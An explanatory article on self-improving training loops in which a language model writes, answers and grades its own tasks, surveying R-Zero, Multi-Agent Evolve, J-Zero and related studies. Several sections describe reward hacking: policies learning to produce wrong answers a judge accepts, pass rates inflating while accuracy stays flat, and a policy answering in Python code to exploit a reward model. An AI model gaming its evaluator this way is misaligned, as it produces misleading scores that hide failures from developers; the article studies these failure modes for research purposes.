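# Self-improving learning loops in which the policy, its tasks and its evaluator adapt to one another

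## The three parts of the loop and the two kinds of score

A self-improving learning loop is a training procedure in which an AI system writes its own practice tasks, attempts them, grades the attempts and learns from the grades. The loop has three parts. The policy is the model that the training is meant to improve. The task generator writes the tasks. The evaluator grades the policy's answers, and it may be a program, a vote among several answers, or another model.

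The idea predates language models. *LongZero* (2026), a recent system for reasoning over long documents, traces it to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Go suits this approach because its rules determine who won and never change. A language model that generates its own mathematics problems has no fixed rules for deciding whether a problem makes sense or an answer is right. In many current systems, that evaluation comes from the model itself or from a second model that also changes during training.

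Developers accept this difficulty because the usual alternative takes a lot of work. Reasoning models mostly learn from large collections of questions with known answers, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Absolute Zero* that the effort of building such collections may soon become unsustainable.

### One round of training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a loop in *Survive or Collapse* whose rounds are easy to follow. One small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acts as both task generator and policy, with a different prompt for each role. In every task, the policy must predict what a short Python program prints for a given input. In the strictest version of the experiment, a round runs as follows.

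1. **Generate.** The model, under the task-writing prompt, produces a program and an input.
2. **Filter.** A Python interpreter runs the program twice. If it runs without error and prints the same thing both times, the task enters the training pool and the printed output becomes the ground truth. Otherwise the task gate rejects it.
3. **Answer.** The model, now under the answering prompt, sees a task from the pool and samples 16 predictions of the output.
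4. **Grade.** A program compares each prediction with the true output and gives it 1 or 0.
5. **Update.** Training makes well-graded answers more likely. It also makes hard tasks more likely: the task generator's reward is 1 minus the share of eight fresh attempts that succeed.

Other systems vary the order. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, trains one part while keeping the other fixed, then switches. If the evaluator is a trainable model, a round can end with an update to the evaluator too, and the updated version then scores the next round's answers.

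The names for the three parts vary more than the designs do. Most papers call the policy the solver. The task generator is called a proposer in *Absolute Zero* and *Survive or Collapse*, a challenger in *R-Zero*, and a conjecturer in work by Bailey and colleagues that Pu and colleagues discuss. The evaluator may be called an executor, verifier, judge or reward model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for evaluators with some guarantee of soundness and "judge" for learned or prompted ones without it, but many authors use these terms more loosely.

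### Learning from a group of answers

Step 5 relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. A raw reward is a poor guide by itself, since full marks on a trivial question mean very little. Older methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, drops the critic and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

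advantage of answer *i* = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

If the policy samples eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than older methods, because the learning signal comes entirely from comparing answers within the group.

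This is why task difficulty matters so much in these loops. Zhao and colleagues give their task generator a reward of zero for a task that the policy always or never solves. For any other task, the reward is 1 minus the policy's success rate, so a task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gets a similar effect with a filter that keeps tasks of medium difficulty.

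The formula depends only on differences between rewards within a group, so adding 0.2 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. It also doesn't depend on whether the grades are correct, so wrong grades will train the policy towards wrong answers just as efficiently.

### Where the grades come from

The most dependable grades come from programs. In *Absolute Zero*, a Python interpreter both validates the tasks and checks the answers. It compares values rather than text, so a set printed in another order still counts as right. Training cannot alter the interpreter. But many tasks have no program that could check them, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with made-up reasoning as highly as a sound derivation.

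Majority voting doesn't need an interpreter. The policy answers the same question several times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label because it is used in place of a ground-truth label but is based only on the model's agreement with itself. If ten samples give 48 six times, 52 three times and 40 once, the pseudo-label is 48. In the simplest scheme, the six matching answers get a score of 1 and the other four get 0. Pu and colleagues also test a graded version in which each answer's score is the fraction of samples that gave it, here 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1.

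If 48 is right, training reinforces the correct answer. If the right answer is 52, training pushes the policy away from it. Next time, seven samples might say 48 and two might say 52, so the average reward under the simple scheme rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while true accuracy falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Voting works to the extent that a model's most common answer tends to be correct. He and colleagues, whose analysis Pu and colleagues cite, similarly conclude that rewards from inside the model succeed when its confidence lines up with correctness and fail otherwise.

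Learned judges score answers to tasks that neither programs nor votes can handle, such as essays or advice. One kind is the reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers, with the better one marked, to give the better answer a higher score. The other kind is a language model with written grading instructions. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instructs its judge to give 1 to 3 points out of 10 to any answer with a factual, logical or calculation error, 4 to 7 to a correct answer with minor omissions or formatting faults, and 8 to 10 only to a flawless one. The same judge scores the questions, and a question joins the pool only if its score reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is therefore both the evaluator and the task gate, so if it favors the wrong questions, it affects the training data as well as the rewards.

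Chen, Wang and Qu's survey ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable of these signals, followed by tests and program execution, learned judges, and a model's own confidence or consistency. The less reliable signals have broader coverage. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

### Two scores

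Write M for the average grade that results when a given policy answers given tasks and a given evaluator marks them. The loop's internal score in round *t* is

M(policy_t, tasks_t, evaluator_t)

and the independent score is

M(policy_t, fixed outside tasks, fixed outside grader).

All three terms of the internal score have the subscript *t*, so a change in the score from one round to the next could come from any of them. In the invented cases below, the outside test is half easy tasks and half hard ones, and its grader makes no mistakes. The loop's evaluator always passes right answers and sometimes passes wrong ones.

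| Case | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Easy share of loop's tasks | Wrong answers passed | Internal score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 50% | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Better policy | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 70 | 70 |
| Easier tasks | 80% | 40% | 75% | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| Laxer evaluator | 80% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 70 | 60 |
| Better policy, harder tasks | 90% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 60 | 70 |
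| Worse policy, easier tasks, laxer evaluator | 75% | 35% | 75% | 25% | 74 | 55 |

In three of these cases the internal score rises from 60 to 70, but the policy has improved in only one. The internal score alone is not enough to tell them apart; that requires re-scoring saved copies of the parts in new combinations. In the fifth row, the policy has improved by ten points on both kinds of task, but the internal score has not moved because the task generator has made the tasks harder to match. A well-designed task generator should produce roughly this result, so a flat internal curve is not a sign of failure. In the last row, the policy has got worse, yet the internal score is the highest in the table.

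The table leaves out reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce the particular wrong answers that the evaluator passes. This can happen while the tasks and the evaluator both stay fixed. Wang and colleagues say a proxy gap makes it possible, meaning a difference between what an answer is really worth and the reward it receives. Reward hacking changes the policy without improving it, and only an outside grader without the same blind spot will reveal this.

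An independent score's tasks and grader must also have played no part in selecting the policy. If a team stops training at the round where a benchmark score peaks and then reports that score, the benchmark has helped to choose the policy and the reported figure is probably slightly too high. An independent score is also limited to the skills its tasks cover, so a policy may improve in ways the score doesn't measure.

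### Plateau, collapse and a rise in the internal score alone

People use "the loop stopped working" for three different outcomes.

In a plateau, the independent score stops rising but holds its level. Pu and colleagues saw this with a strict task gate and program-checked rewards. Accuracy on held-out output-prediction problems rose from about 0.14 to 0.71. It rose quickly until about step 160, then more slowly through replay of pooled tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. In a strictly gated run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of the task generator's late proposals were still entering the pool. Learning stalled because the policy had run out of new tasks, not because the policy itself was faulty.

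In a collapse, the independent score falls well below a level it had already reached, sometimes below where training began. The same system collapsed when the experimenters removed the gate and let in every task the software could parse, and its accuracy ended below 0.01. Collapse can also happen without a bad grader. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu reports a study by Lin of code-writing models in which first-attempt success climbed and then fell, at times to near zero, even though the reward checked the code.

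In the third outcome, the internal score rises while the independent score stays flat. This is the easiest outcome to miss because the policy still works about as well as before and the training curves look healthy. The same survey describes a similar outcome in systems that revise their answers without retraining, where the verifier's scores inflate while accuracy stagnates.

A run can pass from the third outcome, a rise in the internal score alone, into the second, collapse. In the ungated runs with agreement rewards, the gap between average reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the policy was receiving almost the maximum reward while almost all its answers were wrong. A plateau calls for fresh tasks and a collapse for going back to a saved policy, while an internal rise alone means that the score is no longer reliable.

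### Two moving parts or three

In *Absolute Zero*, the policy and the task generator change while the Python interpreter stays fixed. Most of the experimental evidence comes from loops with a fixed part. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, nearly all the papers in their survey study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators are rare. Some two-part loops fix the tasks instead. In self-rewarding training, one model both answers and judges, but its prompts start from an outside collection.

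Loops in which all three parts change are newer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains a separate judge in every round. *Multi-Agent Evolve* uses one model with three prompts as the task generator, policy and judge, so each update changes all three. The judge's only direct reward is for printing its score in the required format, not for grading accurately, even though each update can change its behaviour.

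The number of trained roles is not a reliable way to sort these systems. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains three, but the third is a coder that draws images for the questions, not a grader. A majority vote is untrained and follows a fixed rule, but its verdict on the same question can change from one round to the next because the voters are samples from the current policy. Results from a loop graded by a Python interpreter therefore apply only partly to a loop graded by a vote, and even less to one whose judge is being trained.

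Researchers disagree about the main problem with these loops. Some argue that tasks and evaluators must change with the policy, because the policy soon has little left to learn from a fixed set of tasks or a fixed evaluator. Others worry most about the learned evaluator, since the policy can exploit its errors and retraining may entrench them. A third group argues that whether a run fails depends on which tasks enter the training pool. The most sceptical researchers want stronger evidence that reported gains reflect a better policy and not just a change in how it is scored.

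## The case for letting tasks and evaluators change with the policy

The argument for changing the tasks is that, under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a question once its answers to that question all earn the same reward. As the policy trains on a fixed set of problems, it comes to solve many of the moderately difficult ones every time. It also starts to solve some of the harder ones occasionally, and can then learn from those. But eventually it solves each problem either every time or never, and can learn nothing more from the set.

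Huang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this when they justify the reward in R-Zero. If the policy succeeds on a task with probability *p*, then

distance from the current policy to the best policy ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / 2*β*²

The distance is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the constant *β* controls how much randomness training preserves in the answers. The numerator is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.09 at *p* = 0.9 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so the guaranteed room for improvement is largest on tasks that the policy solves half the time. This is only a lower bound, so it can be zero even when the policy clearly has something to learn, as when it always fails (*p* = 0).

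Chu and colleagues extend the argument to the evaluator. A judge that never changes can reward only the differences in quality that it could detect when training began. Once the policy's answers are all too good for the judge to tell apart, a good answer and an excellent one get nearly the same score. GRPO can make this worse than having no signal, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores and so magnifies small differences. If the judge scores five answers 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last gets an advantage of about +2, the same as a lone right answer among four wrong ones. GRPO reinforces that answer just as strongly even if the extra 0.01 is noise.

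### R-Zero: tasks that follow the policy

R-Zero changes its tasks during training and grades answers by majority vote. It starts with two copies of one base model, using one as the task generator and the other as the policy. Each iteration trains the task generator for five steps and then the policy for 15. R-Zero prompts the generator for a competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

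To score a problem, the loop samples ten answers from the policy and finds the most common one. Write *p̂* for the share of the ten that match it. The task generator's reward is

max(0, 1 − 2|*p̂* − 0.5| − repetition penalty)

The middle term is largest when half the answers agree. The repetition penalty discourages the generator from writing one good problem over and over. The loop uses BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, to measure how much wording each pair of problems in a batch shares, and groups near-copies into clusters. A problem's penalty is its cluster's share of the batch. A problem in the wrong format scores zero.

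Suppose the ten answers to a problem are 84 four times, 126 three times, 42 twice and 210 once. The pseudo-label is 84 and *p̂* is 0.4, so the middle term is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the problem belongs to a cluster of 16 in a batch of 128, the penalty is 0.125 and the reward is 0.675. If nine answers had agreed, the reward would be at most 0.2, and if all ten had agreed, it would be zero.

After training, the task generator writes 8,000 candidate problems. The policy answers each ten times, and the task gate keeps the problems where three to seven answers match the pseudo-label. The example passes with four matches, so the policy trains on it with the pseudo-label, 84, as the correct answer, even if the right answer is 126.

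Huang and colleagues note that the gate's lower limit also works as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a problem is ambiguous or its label unreliable. The reward undermines this quality control because it peaks when half of the policy's own answers contradict the label, so the generator learns to write problems on which a vote is least dependable. The mathematical bound doesn't address this, since its "best policy" is the one that best matches the labels, whether or not they are correct.

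Even so, the benchmark gains are substantial. Over three iterations, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1, or to 49.9 in another of the paper's tables. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3 to 31.2, a gain of 4.9 points, although the abstract reports 7.54. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in mathematics, and two Llama-based models gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. GPT-4o graded the mathematics answers against known solutions, and a program checked the general reasoning answers for exact matches.

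The most direct evidence on co-adaptation comes from comparing trained and untrained task generators. When the problems came from an untrained generator, the 4B model finished 4.9 points lower in mathematics, and the other three models finished 1.5 to 1.8 points lower. The task gate also matters, since without it the 4B model's general reasoning average was 26.7, barely above its starting score.

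### What happens to R-Zero's labels in longer runs

Huang and colleagues drew 200 problems from the task generator after each of the three iterations and used GPT-4o's answers as ground truth. The pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time in the first set, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems had also become harder, as the policy saved after the first iteration scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the last.

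The same test gives some evidence that the policy improved. On the first set, the base model scored 48% and the final policy 61%. On the last set, they scored 44% and 50.5%. On the middle set, they scored 52.5% and 53.5%, but a one-point difference means little with 200 problems.

A separate check, which used labels from Google's Gemini and covered a fourth iteration, was less favorable. The table shows the check's results for the 4B model beside the mathematics averages for three model sizes.

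| | Base model | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, mathematics average | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B model, mathematics average | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4B model, mathematics average | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| 4B model, correct pseudo-labels (%) | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

Most of the gain came early. The 4B model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first iteration, before the tasks had adapted much. All three models later declined, the largest one last, but none fell back to its starting level.

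Wrong labels do not explain well when a model starts to decline. The 4B model scored highest when slightly more than half its labels were wrong, whereas the 0.6B model began to decline when about 30% were wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the only cause. They suspect that training a model on its own output makes it less varied or magnifies its biases. R-Diverse later pursued a related explanation.

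They also tried using one set of weights for both roles. That version peaked at 47.3 after the first iteration and fell to 43.9 by step 60, when only 34% of its labels were right. They guess that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Multi-Agent Evolve: one model in three roles

Multi-Agent Evolve shares weights even more widely, using one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as proposer, solver and judge. Chen and colleagues reward the proposer with the average of three numbers: the judge's score for the question, 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, and a format score. The solver's reward is the average of the judge's score for its answer and a format score.

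The judge is rewarded only for format. It earns 1 for printing exactly one score in the required tags, 0.5 for printing several and 0 otherwise. The policy, tasks and judge all change here, but the judge's reward doesn't depend on accuracy, so a judge that gave every answer full marks in the right tags would earn the maximum.

The best version began with 967 real questions, without their answers, and raised the average over 22 benchmarks by 4.54 points, from 55.33 to 59.87. A version that began with only 16 questions, all written by the model, reached 58.51. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 967 questions with their correct answers lowered the average to 53.87. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the set being small and wide-ranging. Test programs graded the coding benchmarks, and a strong language model graded the rest by comparing answers with the correct ones.

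Chen and colleagues also switched off training for one role at a time. The average score fell by 2.63 points without judge training, 2.08 without solver training and 1.97 without proposer training. They take this as evidence that each role needs training, but the result is hard to interpret because the roles share weights. Switching off the judge's training removed its format reward, but its judgement still changed as the model did. The version without solver training still gained about 2.5 points over the base model, so more than half of the improvement appeared without any direct reward for answering well.

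Another result fits poorly with the idea that the judge's training matters. The judge is rewarded only for format, yet removing the format reward lowered performance by just 0.43 points. If it was removed for every role, the judge had no reward in that run.

The evidence for stability is a little stronger. Chen and colleagues report improvement over more than 250 training steps, compared with 45 for R-Zero at the same batch size. The two systems started from different models, so the comparison is only rough.

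### J-Zero: a judge that learns from how answers were made

J-Zero does train its judge to judge. It builds on a game that Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, set up between a task generator and a policy under a fixed reward model:

min over task generators, max over policies, of the average reward *R*(question, answer)

Kuba and colleagues train the policy and the task generator in a minimax game, where the policy tries to raise the reward and the generator tries to lower it with harder questions. With one reward model, the policy learned to answer most questions in Python code, whether or not code was useful. They fixed this by having a frozen copy of the original model also grade the quality of the exchange. So a policy can exploit a frozen judge well before outgrowing it, and at least in this case, adding a second frozen judge was enough.

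Chu and colleagues keep the game but retrain the judge. Each iteration has three stages.

1. **Train the task generator for five steps.** The judge scores several answers from the policy to each task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The task generator earns 1 minus the average score, less a repetition penalty like R-Zero's. A malformed task earns −1 or less.
2. **Train the policy for 15 steps.** The task generator writes a large pool of tasks, and the loop keeps those on which the judge's scores for the policy's answers vary most. The policy then trains with GRPO to raise its scores.
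3. **Train the judge for eight steps.** The judge learns from pairs of answers in which the loop has marked one as better.

The third stage looks circular because every answer comes from inside the loop, so it isn't obvious where new information about quality could come from. Some earlier systems let the judge choose the better answer, but Chu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the judge's biases. They instead rank the two answers in each pair by how the loop produced them.

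In a *role-asymmetry pair*, the policy and the task generator answer the same task. The policy's answer counts as better because training has rewarded the policy for answering well, whereas the task generator has learned only to write hard tasks.

In a *subtask-amplification pair*, an answer assembled from subtask answers counts as better than the answer the same policy gives in one go. The task generator splits the task into three to five subtasks, the policy answers each, and the task generator combines the results. For a coffee shop's marketing plan, the subtasks might cover its selling point, customers, prices, social media and local partners. The idea comes from iterated amplification, an earlier proposal for supervising AI systems on hard problems by breaking them into parts that a weaker system can handle.

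Role-asymmetry pairs contain answers at or below the policy's current level. A judge trained only on these might never learn to recognize anything better than what the policy already produces. Subtask-amplification pairs add answers that should be above that level.

For each pair, the judge's loss is

−log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the judge scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the better answer ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it puts the worse one ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13. This is the usual way to train a reward model. The unusual part is that neither a person nor a judge has compared the two answers.

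### J-Zero's results and the frozen-judge test

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with R-Zero and G-Zero. G-Zero, which some of R-Zero's developers built later, trains the policy on preference pairs without a judge. Averaged across 4B and 8B models, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than R-Zero, the stronger baseline, on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. The table gives the scores and graders for Qwen3-4B-Base.

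| Benchmark | Grader | Base model | R-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mathematics benchmarks | Answer-checking program, with Qwen3.6-27B as a second check | 44.31 | 48.36 | 51.20 |
| Three general reasoning benchmarks | Answer-matching program | 43.04 | 49.51 | 52.93 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Official checking program | 47.38 | 51.05 | 58.99 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen3.6-27B | 6.22 | 11.38 | 28.56 |
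| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.80 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | gemma-4-31B-it | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | gemma-4-31B-it | 20.83 | 24.59 | 30.36 |

None of these graders was used in training, which matters because the system changes its own judge. But AlpacaEval accounts for about two thirds of the lead on open-ended benchmarks. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to choose which policies to report. They stopped each run when its average on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and reported the last checkpoint before the decline. They did this for every method, so it probably inflates the absolute gains more than the leads over other methods.

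J-Zero's advantage over R-Zero was also much smaller outside the Qwen family. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the task generator and policy, J-Zero led by 1.1 points on checkable benchmarks and 0.3 points on open-ended ones.

J-Zero's scores for the 4B model rose through all ten iterations that the team had the compute to run, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second iteration and then declined. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments with R-Zero, the 4B model peaked at the third iteration, but J-Zero still improved for much longer.

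Chu and colleagues also ran the system with the judge frozen to find out how much of this came from training the judge. The frozen-judge version kept pace with the full system for three iterations and then leveled off. It finished at 52.72 on checkable benchmarks and 16.37 on open-ended ones, against 54.38 and 20.81 for the full system. This is the most direct evidence for the ceiling argument, because the two runs differ only in whether the judge changes.

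With its judge frozen, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable benchmarks and 3.7 on open-ended ones. Training the judge therefore accounts for about a third of J-Zero's full lead over R-Zero for this model on checkable benchmarks and a little over half on open-ended ones. Much of the rest may come from the judge's starting point, an off-the-shelf reward model that could already assess answer quality fairly well. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the loop, not to the reward model's earlier training.

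If the frozen run leveled off because the policy had reached the limit of the judge's ability, a smaller frozen judge should make it level off sooner. Chu and colleagues replaced the 8B judge with a 3B judge from the same series. The frozen 3B judge gave slightly worse results on checkable benchmarks, as expected, but better results on open-ended ones (19.58, against 16.37 for the frozen 8B judge). The ceiling may therefore depend less on the judge's general ability than on how well it suits this policy's answers. Training the judge helped at both sizes, so the practical recommendation to train it still holds.

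Chu and colleagues also tested the judge on RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over the ten iterations. Almost all the improvement came from hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on these rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on easy pairs, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style, fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. A judge that was drifting towards whatever the policy produced would more likely have come to favour elaborate answers, so this result is evidence against drift over ten iterations.

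### When the benchmark stops being informative

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) extends the argument from the grader inside the loop to the benchmark that guides the loop. In this system, a language-model agent acts as the researcher. It looks at another model's results, decides what training data might help, finds or writes the data, retrains the model and tests it again. The usual practice is to guide this process with the total score on one benchmark. When that score stops rising, the model may have reached its limit, or the score may no longer be useful for finding what is wrong.

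The system keeps the target benchmark, called the anchor, and changes what else the agent looks at. Progress counts as stalled when a smoothed measure of improvement stays below 0.1 points per 10,000 added training examples for three iterations. The agent then tries three options in order.

- **Look at the same results in more detail.** On two reading benchmarks, the agent found that 31% of answers were running over the length limit. It traced this to training examples that lacked written-out reasoning. Rewriting them cut the share to 8% and raised the scores from 87.2 to 90.3 and from 66 to 69.
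- **Add harder tasks of the same kind.** The agent picks the hardest level at which a separate reference model still solves between 20% and 60% of the tasks.
- **Add a related benchmark.** The new task may expose a weakness that also matters for the anchor.

Across eight anchors, each with its own training run, the average best score was 73.7, compared with 66.4 when the agent saw only the anchor. Both versions started with the same data and added similar amounts. On four of the anchors, the researchers also tried each of the three options alone. The averages for single options ranged from 77.4 to 79.6, compared with 75.8 for the anchor-only runs and 82.9 for all three options together.

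Harder tasks may help because the data made for them also improves results on easier tasks. In one retrieval test, data that the agent made for the hardest version had almost stopped improving results on that version but still raised scores on the easiest version by 2.1 points per 10,000 examples. An agent that tracked results only on the hardest version would have concluded that this data was useless. Data for easier versions did little for harder ones and sometimes lowered scores.

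These gains are partly in-sample, because the anchor's score helped determine which data to keep. A better test is PostTrainBench, a separate benchmark for agents that train models. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* reports that, with a frozen copy of its procedures, scores on this benchmark rose from 30.3 to 37.2 for one agent model and from 35.7 to 42.3 for another. Those procedures also included fixes for the agent's recurring mistakes, such as contaminated data and repeated experiments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing what the agent observes.

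### What this view concedes about drift

Supporters of co-adaptation accept that a loop can drift, and they report examples. Huang and colleagues call the falling accuracy of R-Zero's labels a potential bottleneck and see the later decline as a sign of some inherent instability. Chen and colleagues found that poor prompts or settings could lead their proposer to write only open-ended writing questions, after which the model did worse on most benchmarks. Their judge also scores the questions, because a reward for difficulty alone would encourage ones that nobody can answer, but the judge itself is not rewarded for accuracy.

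The most important concession Chu and colleagues make in J-Zero is not letting the judge label its own training pairs. This safeguard depends on the intended answer actually being better, but in the first iteration an outside judge preferred the assembled answer, which was meant to be the better one, in only 21.1% of subtask-amplification pairs. J-Zero also penalizes its task generator and policy for moving too far from a reference model but has no such penalty for the judge. Its ten iterations include only 80 judge updates, so the good RM-Bench result covers a fairly short period of change and may not hold in longer runs. The same doubt applies to other systems that evolve an evaluator alongside the agents it grades, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

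*Sage-Evolve-Preview* sets the strictest limits. The agent may revise its prompts, tools and choice of what to observe, but it cannot change the anchor, the evaluator or the checks on new data. The loop tests every new model on the anchor and discards data that lowers the anchor score by more than half a point. When the agent changes what it observes, the loop resets its record of progress so that it never compares scores measured in different ways. This form of co-adaptation depends on a fixed anchor, so it requires a trustworthy benchmark for the target skill before training starts. Such a benchmark is hard to build for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, and J-Zero made its largest gain on requests like these, in AlpacaEval 2.0.

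## The case that the learned evaluator is the weak point

A *reference-free* judge is given only the task and the policy's answer, with no correct answer for comparison. The case against these judges is that the policy learns to produce whatever they accept, including wrong answers that look right, which may be easier to learn than right ones. Retraining the judge may not help. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

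### How the pass rate can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose that a judge either accepts or rejects each answer. Write *a* for the policy's accuracy, *r* for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *w* for the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

pass rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

If a policy has an accuracy of 0.20 and its judge accepts every right answer, a pass rate of 0.72 means that 0.52 of all answers are wrong but accepted. Wrong answers make up 0.80 of the total, so the judge accepts 0.52 / 0.80 = 65% of them. If the pass rate later rises to 0.94 at the same accuracy, the judge must be accepting 0.74 / 0.80, or about 93%, of wrong answers. The policy solves no more problems than before, so the whole increase comes from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

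Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this model to calculate how far the pass rate can exceed accuracy. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so it can never be more than 1 − *a*. The maximum gap is 0.10 for a policy that gets 90% of its answers right and 0.80 for one that gets 20% right. In a self-improving loop, a task generator that holds the policy's accuracy near one half therefore keeps the maximum gap at about 0.50, however good the policy becomes.

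### Overoptimization and self-rewarding models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a version of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and optimized policies against a learned imitation of it. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold score first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, and then declined. The curve they fitted is

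change in gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, the gold score peaks at *d* ≈ 4.5 and is back where it started at *d* ≈ 12.2.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same curve fits these methods, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

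Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change too. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, scored its own answers out of five, and they trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The updated model then judged the next round. In the main experiments, a separate fixed model wrote the prompts. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% in the first version to 20.44% in the third. It did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

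Before the first round, the self-rewarding model learned to judge from examples that agreed with human rankings, but the later rounds didn't train this skill directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the method by having the model also judge its own judgements and learn from the better ones. Its judgements came to agree more closely with people's, but the researchers had to add a length control because the answers kept growing longer. Both projects relied mainly on other language models to grade the final answers, so preferences that these graders share with the training judge could explain part of the gains.

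### Zhou's hidden answer check

Zhou avoids that difficulty by using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, from the GSM8K collection, and hiding the answers from the judge. In each iteration, a Qwen3 model gives four answers to each of 128 training questions, then scores them using a judging prompt. Zhou pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question and trains the model on the pairs with DPO. Most runs last two iterations, and Zhou repeats the main ones with three random seeds. A program checks the final answers to separate test questions for an exact match, and neither the judge nor the training uses the results.

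Zhou had the policy answer in a short structured format, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the 4B model's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while its accuracy fell from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers, so the result is close to the worked example above.

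The next table gives the average results for four model sizes on a smaller set of 128 test questions.

| Model size | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 |

When Zhou repeated the training with rewards from the exact-match check, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the gap barely changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from DPO itself.

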